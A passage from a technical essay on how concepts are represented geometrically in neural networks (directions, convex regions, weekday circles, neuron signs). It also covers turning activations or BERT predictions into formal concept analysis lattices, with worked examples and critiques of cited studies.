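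A small example of theirs, slightly adapted, shows why. Suppose a model has six tokens, a to f, whose vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a by itself a "lant". On Park and colleagues' scaling, the vector for "blegg" is the average (a + b + c)/3 and the vector for "lant" is a. The dot product of the two is 1/3, and so is the dot product of "blegg" with itself. The step from "blegg" to "lant" is therefore perpendicular to "blegg", although both words are nonsense. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum a + b + c, for which this particular relation fails, but taking the average repairs it.)

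Gemma has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular. They can be nearly perpendicular, though, because the cosine between two random directions in that space averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.02.

Park and colleagues concede part of this objection in the version of their paper published at ICLR in 2025. Its appendix shows that random vectors also give a right angle whenever the parent's list of words contains the child's. In one of the paper's controls, a randomly chosen concept replaces the parent, and the cosine moves far from 0. This control is weaker than it looks. If u and v are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between v and u − v is −0.71, so unrelated concepts fail the test because they are perpendicular.

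A better control estimates each concept from its own random 70% of words, so the child's list is no longer inside the parent's. With the real unembeddings the cosines stay close to 0, but with shuffled ones they move to around −0.2, about nine times the chance spread of 0.02. This happens because shuffled words have nothing in common, so their average is mostly sampling noise, and the noise differs between the child's and parent's samples. The control is therefore good evidence that the words of a real concept share a direction.

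A dot product near 0 between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child is weaker evidence that the geometry records which concept falls under which. Suppose each concept's vector is the plain average of its words' vectors, which Park and colleagues treat as similar to their own estimate. If several children divide up a parent's words, the parent's vector is the average of theirs, weighted by size. With the same weights, the steps from parent to children sum to 0, and so do their dot products with the parent. This holds for any division of the words, even an arbitrary one, so the only open question is whether each child's dot product is near 0 separately.

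The emotion words are less of a problem for Park and colleagues' theory than the nonsense categories are. Their theorem predicts a score of 0 for any word that lacks an attribute, and Golechha and colleagues found that words for joy scored around 0 on the sadness direction. They had expected negative scores because joy and sadness are opposites. A formal context also leaves the sadness cell empty for both joy and a table leg, so representing the opposition requires a separate column for "joyful".

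For building a lattice, held-out words are a better test of an attribute direction than right angles. A direction should get a column in the table if it also picks out members that weren't used to estimate it. The order should then be calculated from the crosses in the table, not from the angles. Whitening changes the angles but not the table, because it maps each flat boundary to another flat boundary with the same words on each side.

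### Hierarchy from word counts

If the pattern isn't just an artefact, it still needs an explanation, and Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace it to how often words appear near each other. For words i and j, they use a statistic that is close to log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ) when the ratio inside is near 1. It compares how often the two words occur together, Pᵢⱼ, with how often they would do so by chance. Their assumption, which they checked on WordNet, is that this statistic falls with the number of steps between the words in the hierarchy. The curve they fitted is

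f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d)

which gives 0.57 for a parent and child (one step), 0.17 for siblings (two steps) and 0.05 at three steps.

The coordinates of word2vec embeddings come from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of these statistics, the directions along which the words spread out most. In a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom, the first eigenvector has the same sign for all seven words. The second has one sign for the plants and the other for the animals, and the next two separate flower from tree and bird from fish. Nava and Wyart prove that in any balanced binary tree, broad splits come before the finer splits within them.

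They then sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words from WordNet for each starting word. The leading directions in both word2vec and Gemma 2B matched the theory much better than shuffled words did. Embeddings computed from the fitted curve alone also reproduced Park and colleagues' near-right angles, so a model can produce such angles without a special mechanism for hierarchy.

The signs of the eigenvectors can serve as yes-or-no attributes in a table. They run from general to specific, and nobody has to name them beforehand. But they reflect which words people use together, and the network may not rely on them when it answers a question about animals.

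The two studies also don't test whether a network represents multiple inheritance, which distinguishes a lattice from a tree. Some concepts in WordNet have several parents, but Park and colleagues used only one parent for each child, and Nava and Wyart turned the whole hierarchy into a tree before measuring distances.

### Convex regions

A class may also occupy a region that no single direction identifies. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts correspond to convex regions of a conceptual space, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or size. His reasons include the way people divide up the colours and the relative ease of learning convex regions. *The Conceptual VAE* (2022) uses this idea to define a concept with sharp borders as a convex subset of a conceptual space.

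Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) devised two scores for this in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, an early version of the study that Jensen reported. Both scores start from pairs of points that the network assigns to the same class.

- For Euclidean convexity, they place ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between the pair, feed each one through the remaining layers, and count how many the network still assigns to the class.
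- For graph convexity, they link every data point to its ten nearest neighbours, find the shortest path between the pair along these links, and count how many of the points on the way belong to the class.

The graph score suits curved surfaces because the path can follow the data around a bend. The two scores can disagree when a class is made of two separate clumps. Such a class can have a perfect Euclidean score if points in the gap are not assigned to another class, but a low graph score if the shortest path runs through other classes. Across classes, the correlation between the scores was 0.57. Whitening preserves Euclidean convexity, as any invertible linear map does, but it can change which points are neighbours and therefore the graph score.

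Tětková and colleagues tested networks for images, text, speech, wrist movements and pictures of blood cells. Every score was well above the level for random labels, about 1/C for C classes. That level is low, at 0.25 for the four kinds of physical activity and 0.001 for the 1,000 kinds of image, and any tendency of a class to cluster would produce a higher score. In the activity network before fine-tuning (further training on the labelled classes), Euclidean convexity was about 80% in the first layer they measured and rose to 100% in the last.

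The 100% Euclidean convexity in the last layer is guaranteed, because the network computes a linear score for each class there and picks the highest. Linear scores change at a constant rate along a line, so a class that wins at two points also wins everywhere on the line between them. So only results from earlier layers can be evidence about Euclidean convexity.

Some evidence suggests that convexity matters in practice. Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning tended to be easier for the network to recognise afterwards, with correlations of 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean one. These correlations are weak, corresponding to only 5 or 6% of the variation between classes. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) also found that convexity in image networks correlates with how well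 the networks match human behaviour.

Convexity helps with a lattice because flat boundaries can always cut out a convex region. A disc would need infinitely many boundaries, but a table has finitely many objects, so one boundary for each object outside the region is enough. Each boundary becomes an attribute, and the concept is the meet of those attributes. This could still take a great many columns, most of which would have no obvious name.

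Convexity alone also doesn't produce a hierarchy. The classes in these experiments are mutually exclusive, so a table with one column per class gives a flat lattice, with the classes side by side as in the one-day weekday table. Placing "eagle" under "bird" also requires a region for "bird".

### Circles and other curves

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, have an internal order that a region or a single direction doesn't fully capture. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. They projected the hidden vectors on the token for the starting day onto the two directions in which those vectors varied most, and the days formed a ring. In layer 8 of Mistral, they also found the plane of the ring by clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder.

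A plot of seven points can suggest a ring that isn't there. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) used a check that doesn't depend on a plot. They averaged the vectors for each day and found the shortest round trip through the seven averages, measuring distances in all the dimensions. The shortest trip always visited the days in calendar order. There are 360 different round trips through seven points, so this would rarely happen by chance.

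The circle has much the same origin as the tree. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observed that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves the matrix of co-occurrences unchanged. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves around the year, and the two longest waves give month m the coordinates

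(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

which lie on a circle. The same reasoning explains why historical years form a curve. Karkada and colleagues found that the shapes survive even without any of the sentences in which two months occur together, provided the embedding has a moderate number of dimensions. They explain this by a hidden variable behind the statistics. If that variable is the season, for example, words like "snow" carry information about it too.

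*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) explains such shapes formally by relating the geometry of the activations to the structure of an underlying feature, such as the calendar.

Curves also appear in how models represent quantities they compute as they read. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model's input is a series of tokens that doesn't state the line width, so the model has to count characters. The counts lie on a low-dimensional curved manifold, which families of sparse features divide up. The paper compares these features to place cells, the neurons in an animal's brain that each respond to a particular location.

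If each feature is active over a range of counts and neighbouring ranges overlap, the features can serve directly as attributes for the lattice, as the runs of three days did in the weekday example.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied how two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B represent ordered quantities: bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. The representations formed clean curves when the model could read the value off the token itself, but had more dimensions or no coherent shape when it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning.

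### Whether anything lies between the days

Drawing a smooth curve through seven averages does not show that the points between them mean anything. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday could represent Monday night, uncertainty between the two days, or nothing. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and ran further checks in Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL.

They first moved the vector for a weekday around the fitted curve at layer 2 in equal steps and recorded the effect on the model's output. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2, on the curve and around it, affect layer 28. The effect was weakest along seven spokes, one through each day. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes, but they had moved the vector at layer 28, close to the output, where few layers remain to turn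 a gradual change into a jump.

Time of day did not fill the gaps between weekdays on the ring. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a weekday towards the day before. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but for clock times it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" had effects of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the plane of the ring, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours.

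In sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector also mostly stayed near the spoke of one of the two days instead of falling between them. When the sentence favoured neither day, the vector moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre.

Seven separate states fit these results better than a continuous ring, but Gupta and colleagues caution that a weak reaction to small changes has not been shown to indicate a real state, and that the model's scores for the weekday words themselves account for part of the pattern. Weekdays are also discrete to begin with, so a continuous concept such as colour might well behave differently. For a formal context, the result supports treating the days as seven objects, without adding rows for points in between. It doesn't rule out attributes for runs of neighbouring days, since the seven states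 still lie in calendar order.

In the experiment on ordinary text, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web page excerpts, each ending in a day of the week. Vectors for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while the averages for neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. If the scatter is equal in all directions, the line halfway between neighbouring days is about one standard deviation from each day's average, so a fixed threshold would put many excerpts on the wrong side.

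Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. To remove this shift, Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven vectors. The scatter fell to 0.23, which puts the halfway line nearly three standard deviations away. A similar correction would be useful before filling in a table from vectors in context.

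### Tokens that don't fit a manifold

The manifold hypothesis can also fail at individual points. On a smooth surface with d dimensions, the number of evenly scattered points within a short distance r of a given point grows like r^d, so doubling the distance on a two-dimensional surface quadruples the number. If the exponent changes abruptly as r increases, a smooth surface describes that neighbourhood poorly.

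*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) lists tokens at which a statistical test rejects the hypothesis in Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They include "Georgia", "Environmental", "relations" and "wins", with p-values below 0.001. Because vocabularies are large, some values this low will occur by chance. We would expect about 50 in 50,000 independent tests, so a long list is better evidence than any single entry.

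These results are compatible with the weekdays forming a circle in the hidden layers. The results concern the input table, where "wins" has the same vector as a noun and as a verb. Also, a space can be irregular around some tokens while the vectors for one concept still form a neat curve. The results are a bigger problem for graph convexity and other methods that treat shortest paths between neighbours as paths along a smooth surface.

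### Matching attributes to shapes

Different shapes call for different columns in the formal context:

| Shape | Suitable attributes |
|---|---|
| A direction on which held-out members of a class score high | One column for the class |
| A convex region | Several directions with thresholds, whose overlap is the region |
| Regions that exclude one another | Broader attributes as well, since the regions alone give a flat lattice |
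| Separate clusters around a circle | One column per cluster, plus runs of neighbours if the order matters |
| A curve of ordered values | Overlapping ranges, or a series such as "at least 10" and "at least 20" |
| No stable shape | Attributes from outside the geometry, or from a different layer |

A set of objects can need more than one geometric structure. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that the main direction for clock time lies at 88 degrees to the plane of the weekdays, so the two vary almost independently. A table of sentences about appointments could have seven columns for the days and a few more for ranges of hours, and "Monday morning" would be the meet of "Monday" and "morning".

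## Turning activations into a table of objects and attributes

Conceptual scaling is FCA's term for converting numbers, such as a network's activations, into the yes-or-no attributes that a formal context requires. A researcher has to decide which attributes to derive from each measurement, and a small change in that decision can reorder the concepts.

### One threshold

The simplest scale derives one attribute from each measurement, and an object has the attribute if its value reaches a threshold. Suppose a network gives the four animals of the earlier table these invented scores for flying:

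| | eagle | bat | penguin | dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying score | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.4 | −1.9 |

One way to set the threshold is to take the midpoint between the average scores of the known fliers and the known non-fliers. These averages are 1.95 and −0.75, so the threshold is 0.6. Only the eagle and the bat score higher, which is correct, and the lattice has its original ten concepts.

At a threshold of 0.3, the penguin also gets a cross for "flies", which makes one of the table's sixteen cells wrong. Because of this error, every feathered animal in the table is marked as flying, and the table yields the false rule "feathered things fly". The eagle's attributes (flies, feathered) are also a subset of the penguin's (flies, feathered, swims), which puts the penguin's concept below the eagle's, as if penguins were a kind of eagle. The eagle no longer has a concept to itself, and the lattice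 shrinks to nine concepts.

| Threshold | Animals that "fly" | Formal concepts | New false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | eagle | 8 | flying things have feathers |
| 0.6 | eagle, bat | 10 | none |
| 0.3 | eagle, bat, penguin | 9 | feathered things fly |
| −2.0 | all four | 7 | everything flies |

The midpoint of the averages can also misclassify an object. If the dolphin scored −4.1 instead of −1.9, the midpoint would drop to 0.05 and the penguin would be classified as a flier, although its own score hadn't changed. Halfway between the lowest flier and the highest non-flier is 1.1, which depends only on the scores of the bat and the penguin. Both methods also need labelled examples. These are available for an attribute direction fitted to examples, but a neuron doesn't come with any.

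### Opposites and ordered thresholds

A single "flies" column records that the eagle and the bat share an attribute, but not that the penguin and the dolphin both lack it. Paired attributes record both facts. An object gets a cross under "flies" if its score is above the threshold and under "flightless" if it isn't. At a threshold of 0.6, "flightless" has the same extent as "swims", so the lattice still has ten concepts, but it gains the rule that everything flightless swims, which would be false for an ostrich.

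Pairing every attribute prevents any object's concept from lying below another's. Each object has exactly one attribute from each pair, so all rows have the same number of crosses, and no row can contain all the crosses of another unless the two are identical. The penguin could never be below the eagle, and "eagle" could not be below "bird" if both were rows in the table. Any hierarchy has to come from the groups that the objects form.

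Ordered thresholds avoid committing to a single cut-off. Suppose "at least 0", "at least 1" and "at least 2" replace the "flies" column. The eagle gets three crosses, the bat two, the penguin one and the dolphin none. The lattice now has eleven concepts, the original ten plus the group of eagle, bat and penguin. Every feathered animal scores at least 0, which doesn't imply that penguins fly. If "at most" columns are added too, the overlap of two columns can pick out an interval, such as scores from 0 to 2. However, this method needs several columns per measurement, and someone still has to choose the thresholds.

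### Intervals without thresholds

Pattern structures, which Bernhard Ganter and Sergei Kuznetsov defined in 2001, do without thresholds. Each object keeps a description, such as an interval of scores, and an operation combines two descriptions into the most specific one that covers both:

[a, b] ⊓ [c, d] = [min(a, c), max(b, d)]

The eagle's description is [2.1, 2.1] and the penguin's is [0.4, 0.4], so their combined description is [0.4, 2.1]. The bat's score of 1.8 falls inside this interval, so the closure of eagle and penguin also contains the bat. The same three animals counted as flying at a threshold of 0.3, but their shared description is now just "scores from 0.4 to 2.1".

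With several measurements, each object has one interval per measurement, and the combined description is a box. If the eagle, penguin and bat had feather scores of 1.9, 2.0 and −1.5, the bat would fall outside the box, and the closure would contain only the two birds.

A pattern concept is a pair (A, d), where d is the most specific description that covers every object in A, and A, called the extent, contains every object that d covers. Alam and colleagues explain that one pattern concept lies below another when its extent is contained in the other's, and that this order again gives a lattice.

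Using intervals can produce too many concepts, because every run of neighbouring scores on a single measurement has its own interval. Four different scores give 10 intervals and 1,000 give 500,500, many of which will differ only by noise. In *Revisiting Pattern Structure Projections*, Buzmakov, Kuznetsov and Napoli (2015) note that pattern structures require a lot of computation and study projections, which simplify the descriptions first. For example, one could widen every interval so that it starts and ends at whole numbers. This brings thresholds back, but they are evenly spaced rather than set where somebody thought flying began.

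### Hirth and Hanika's conceptual views

Hirth and Hanika (2022) applied paired attributes to entire image classifiers in *Formal Conceptual Views in Neural Networks*, and revised the method in 2026. They use the neurons of the last hidden layer, where a network has already combined much of the information about its input, as the attributes. This means nobody has to list attributes beforehand or train a second network to find them.

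The method starts with two tables of numbers. The object view O has a row for each image, with the activation of every neuron. The class view W has a row for each class, with the weight each neuron carries in the score for that class. Images and classes are therefore points in the same space, and the network's score for class c on image g is

O(g) · W(c) + b

where b is the bias, a constant that training sets. As an invented example with two neurons, let an image have activations (2, −1), and let the weights be (0.5, −0.3) for "plum" and (−0.4, 0.6) for "lemon". Without biases, the scores are 1.3 and −1.4, so the network answers "plum".

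In the symbolic view, both tables become formal contexts. An image has attribute n if neuron n's activation is above a threshold δ_O, and the opposite attribute n̄ if it isn't. A class has n if its weight for neuron n is above a second threshold, δ_W, and n̄ if it isn't. In the example, with both thresholds at 0, the image and "plum" have the same row, positive on the first neuron and negative on the second, while "lemon" has the reverse.

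### How well the numerical tables match the network

Hirth and Hanika tested the numerical tables on 24 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of 100,000 test images, they found the class whose row in W was closest to the image's row in O. Fidelity is the share of images for which this class matched the network's prediction. With Euclidean distance, fidelity ranged from 0.575 for MobileNetV1 to 0.999 for ResNet152V2, and 22 of the 24 networks scored above 0.93. Cosine similarity gave lower fidelity for every network, with only 0.314 for ResNet152V2.

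The high Euclidean scores are less impressive than they look, because the squared distance between an image and a class is

‖O(g) − W(c)‖² = ‖O(g)‖² + ‖W(c)‖² − 2 O(g) · W(c)

The first term is the same for every class. If the class rows are about equally long and the biases are small, the nearest class must also have the highest score, whatever the network has learned. Differences in length also stop mattering when the activations are large enough. In ResNet152V2 the activations average 94, while the weights have a standard deviation of 0.026, so the last term dominates. MobileNetV1's biases are unusually spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.744, which probably explains part of its low score. Cosine similarity does not depend on the lengths of the class rows, and ResNet152V2's result of 0.314 with this measure suggests that those lengths affect many of its answers.

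So fidelity here confirms that the two tables preserve the network's final calculation. It isn't evidence that individual neurons stand for concepts.

The same tables can be used to compare architectures. Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, so their points can't be compared coordinate by coordinate. Hirth and Hanika therefore used the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is based on the matching between two sets of points that best preserves the distances within each set. They computed it on a tenth of the test images. The resulting plots showed clusters of networks, often with similar architectures, and the clusters were finer in the class view than in the object view. When they instead measured how often the networks gave the same answers, almost all the networks looked very different from one another.

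Two networks at distance zero can still give different lattices. Suppose two images lie at (2, 1) and (1, 2), so both are positive on both neurons and have the same row in the table. Rotating the space by 45 degrees moves them to (0.7, 2.1) and (−0.7, 2.1). The distance between them is unchanged, but their rows now differ because the second image is negative on the first neuron. The lattice depends on where the points lie relative to the neurons' axes, which the distances between points don't determine.

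### The activation function

An activation function is the last step in computing a neuron's output, and it determines whether a threshold of zero makes sense. ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Tanh maps every value into the range from −1 to 1 and keeps its sign. Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, but it can output slightly negative values. A linear neuron leaves its value unchanged.

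To measure the effect, Hirth and Hanika used Fruits-360, which has 67,692 training images and 22,688 test images of 131 types of fruit and vegetables. They trained one architecture ten times for each combination of activation function and layer size, and repeated the nearest-class test using only the signs. Fidelity, in per cent, was:

| Activation function | 16 neurons | 64 neurons | 512 neurons |
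|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 94.3 | 97.7 | 97.6 |
| ReLU | 79.9 | 90.0 | 88.2 |
| Swish | 77.1 | 89.6 | 86.7 |
| Linear | 55.5 | 68.3 | 81.5 |

They also tried means, medians and other ways of setting the threshold, but zero consistently gave the best fidelity. With tanh, a threshold of zero splits the activations into two nearly equal halves, and they recommend tanh for this method.

None of the 24 ImageNet networks uses Tanh in the last hidden layer, and most did badly when only the signs of their activations were kept. Fidelity was between 0.000 and 0.567 for the 16 networks with ReLU and between 0.758 and 0.957 for the eight with Swish. A ReLU neuron is never negative, so n̄ can only mean that its activation is exactly 0. If nearly all neurons are above 0 for every image, nearly every image gets the same row. A higher threshold, or a different one for each neuron, might help, and the paper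 on the revised method lists such scales as future work.

Every ImageNet class still had a unique row, which Hirth and Hanika take to mean that perfect classification is possible in principle. This condition is easy to meet, because with more than a thousand neurons, even 1,000 rows of random signs would almost certainly all differ.

### Five fruit classifiers and their lattices

The results are better for five Fruits-360 networks that end in a layer of 16 Tanh neurons. When only the signs were used, the nearest class matched the network's answer for 96.4 to 99.7% of images. A decision tree trained on the signs was right for 85.7 to 97.5% of images, while one trained on the original numbers was right for under 2%. The result for the original numbers is odd, because they contain at least as much information as the signs and a decision tree can split them at zero. The tree may have learned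 its cut-offs from weights and then been applied to activations on a different scale.

Sixteen signs allow 65,536 different rows. In three of the five networks, all 131 classes had different rows. One network gave the same row to a cherry and a plum, and another gave the same row to two red apples, Apple Red and Pink Lady. If the rows were random, each network would have only about 0.13 matching pairs on average, and the matching fruits would be no more likely than any others to look alike. The matches are a small piece of evidence that the signs reflect what the fruits look like, though better evidence than the fidelity scores.

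The lattices with 16 neurons have between 126,487 and 134,100 formal concepts, and those with 32 have more than three million. Without the opposites n̄, the 16-neuron lattices have only between 5,200 and 6,573. Hirth and Hanika treat the size of the lattice as an upper limit on how many concepts a network has learned.

Choosing the signs by coin toss would give lattices of almost the same size. A selection of signs is an intent if at least one row matches all of them and the matching rows include both signs on every other neuron. Adding up the probabilities for 131 random rows and 16 neurons gives an average of about 139,000 concepts, or about 6,400 without the opposites. The trained networks with opposites have 3 to 9% fewer concepts than the random average. Which fruits are grouped together may still be meaningful, but the number of concepts is a very poor measure of how much a network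 has learned.

To connect neurons with words, Hirth and Hanika added a table of known facts about each fruit, such as its colour, shape and place in the biological classification. They then used subgroup discovery, which searches for combinations of attributes that make some target unusually common. One rule they found is that fruits that are not brown, stained, orange or star-shaped have neuron 13 at or below its threshold. In the other direction, if neurons 9, 13 and 14 are all at or below their thresholds, the fruit is orange with a confidence of about 0.54. This second rule fails nearly half the time, so it isn't an implication in FCA, which allows no exceptions. It may still be useful if few fruits are orange overall, but it only hints at what the three neurons represent.

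### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

The standard objection to using neurons as attributes is that many respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 study of a small language model, concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several AI agents to explain neurons, also starts from the observation that many neurons in language models respond to several distinct patterns.

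The leading explanation for mixed neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its layer has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three unrelated features by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The last two are both negative on the first neuron, so a table with paired attributes gives them a shared attribute, and the lattice groups them under a concept even though they are unrelated. They have opposite signs on the second neuron, so each still has its own concept lower in the lattice, as the meet of two neuron attributes. Mixed neurons mainly add spurious concepts above the meaningful ones.

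*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, points out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that a neuron with several meanings doesn't prove it.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire goes further and argues that the best-known evidence was misread. Cammarata helped to find some of that evidence. InceptionV1, an early image network, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret. This is encouraging for conceptual views, which use the last hidden layer, but it also means that whether neurons are interpretable can depend on the architecture.

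Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron's two poles resemble the paired attributes n and n̄, except that n̄ also covers activations close to zero.

The percentages come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata notes that they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Its column would therefore mean "Titanic" at a high threshold and something much vaguer at a low one. Using ordered thresholds could keep both attributes, with the Titanic passages below the wider group in the lattice.

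*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to prefer high thresholds. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its range. Splitting such a neuron at zero would put a cross in every row, mostly for activations that hardly matter. Two columns, one for strongly positive activations and one for strongly negative ones, would fit these results better, and most objects would have no cross in either. However, Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons with several unrelated meanings.

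One can also look at what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

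This doesn't remove the objection for someone building a table from activations. The "John" column would group passages about hacking with passages about the Bible, which would confuse anyone trying to label it by topic. The attribute these passages share is that "John" belongs in the answer, so the label has to come from the model's output. Neurons also aren't the best columns when labelled examples are available. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

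These results concern the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that have activation functions. They don't extend to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to share dimensions in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because sharing in both would cause too much interference. If that's right, it may make sense to give each MLP neuron its own column in the table, but not each coordinate of the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe the model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

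A sparse set can still contain a great many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study didn't test Cammarata's 90% estimate, which is about what neurons mean rather than how many are needed. Even if each of those neurons had a single clear meaning, a row with 286,000 crosses would be too long to read, so a usable table needs a selection of neurons as well as good thresholds.

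## Building a lattice from a language model's predictions and embeddings

When a column stands for a neuron, somebody has to work out afterwards what the neuron represents. With a language model, researchers can start from named attributes such as "can fly" and use the model to decide which objects get a cross. They can infer the crosses from the words the model predicts in suitable sentences, or they can fit a direction for each attribute in the space of the model's hidden vectors.

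### Filling in the blanks

*From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong and Staab, 2025) uses the predictions of BERT, an early language model that Google trained to guess words hidden anywhere in a sentence. The method starts with a list of objects, a list of attributes and a few sentence patterns with one blank for an object and one for an attribute, such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___".

1. Fill one blank and let the model predict the other. With "fly" in the second blank, BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the first, and the researcher keeps the probabilities of the listed animals.
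2. Repeat this for every attribute and every pattern. Each combination of object, attribute and pattern now has a probability.
3. Pool the patterns, by taking either the average or the largest of the probabilities for each object and attribute.
4. Put a cross wherever the pooled probability p satisfies

(ln p − ln p_min) / (ln p_max − ln p_min) > α

Here p_min and p_max are the smallest and largest pooled probabilities in the whole table, and α is a threshold between 0 and 1. The crosses then determine the formal concepts in the usual way.

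The procedure takes little computation because one prompt gives the probabilities of all the objects at once. The 26,550 combinations of 354 animals, 25 behaviours and three patterns require only 75 prompts, and extracting any of the study's tables took at most a minute. But the predicted blank can hold only a single token, so the list of animals leaves out every name that BERT splits into several tokens.

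The method needs logarithms because most of the probabilities are tiny. As an invented example, suppose the probabilities run from 0.0000001 to 0.1, and that after "can fly" the eagle has a probability of 0.01 and the penguin 0.0002. At α = 0.5 the cut-off is 0.0001, so both animals count as flying. At α = 0.6 the cut-off is about 0.0004, so only the eagle does. Xiong and Staab got their best results at about α = 0.6, and results were only slightly worse at higher thresholds.

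The cut-off still depends on the largest and smallest entries in the table. Adding an obscure animal with a probability of 0.000000001 for some behaviour lowers the cut-off at α = 0.6 to about 0.00006. The penguin then counts as a flying animal again, although its own probabilities have not changed.

Word frequency is another problem. When the animal is the word to be predicted, the probability of its name depends on how common the name is as well as on whether the animal can fly. "Dog" could get a higher probability than "osprey" just because it is a more common word. Dividing by each name's probability in a neutral sentence could correct for this, but the published method does not do it.

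### Countries, animals and diseases

The researchers used three test tables. They took the official languages of countries and other regions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the diseases and symptoms from a public dataset. They compiled the animal behaviours themselves.

| Table | Objects | Attributes | Cells with a cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region–language | 165 | 45 | 2.6% |
| Animal–behaviour | 354 | 25 | 40.3% |
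| Disease–symptom | 122 | 33 | 6.8% |

The first measure was mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. On region–language, the standard-sized BERT scored 0.842 using the largest probability over the patterns. BERT clearly has this information, since it ranked the correct language first 75.1% of the time and in the top ten 97.5% of the time. A baseline that used the distance between the last-layer vectors of the region and the language recovered it much less well, scoring 0.340. A random ordering of 45 languages would score about 0.10.

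The best score on animal–behaviour was only about 0.21. The paper doesn't specify whether the 25 behaviours or the 354 animals were ranked, so it's unclear how this compares with chance. A random order of the 25 behaviours, about ten of which are true of a typical animal, would score about 0.15, or 0.21 if the other true behaviours are first removed. A random order of the 354 animals, with the other correct ones removed, would score about 0.03. The animals seem more likely to have been ranked, because the distance baseline put the right answer in the top ten at most 10% of the time, while a random order of 25 would do so 40% of the time.

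A second test measured how well the method predicts which concepts each object belongs to. An object belongs to a concept if it has all of the concept's attributes. The test used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the method's positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the true cases that it finds). The large version of BERT had the best F1 on region–language, 0.709.

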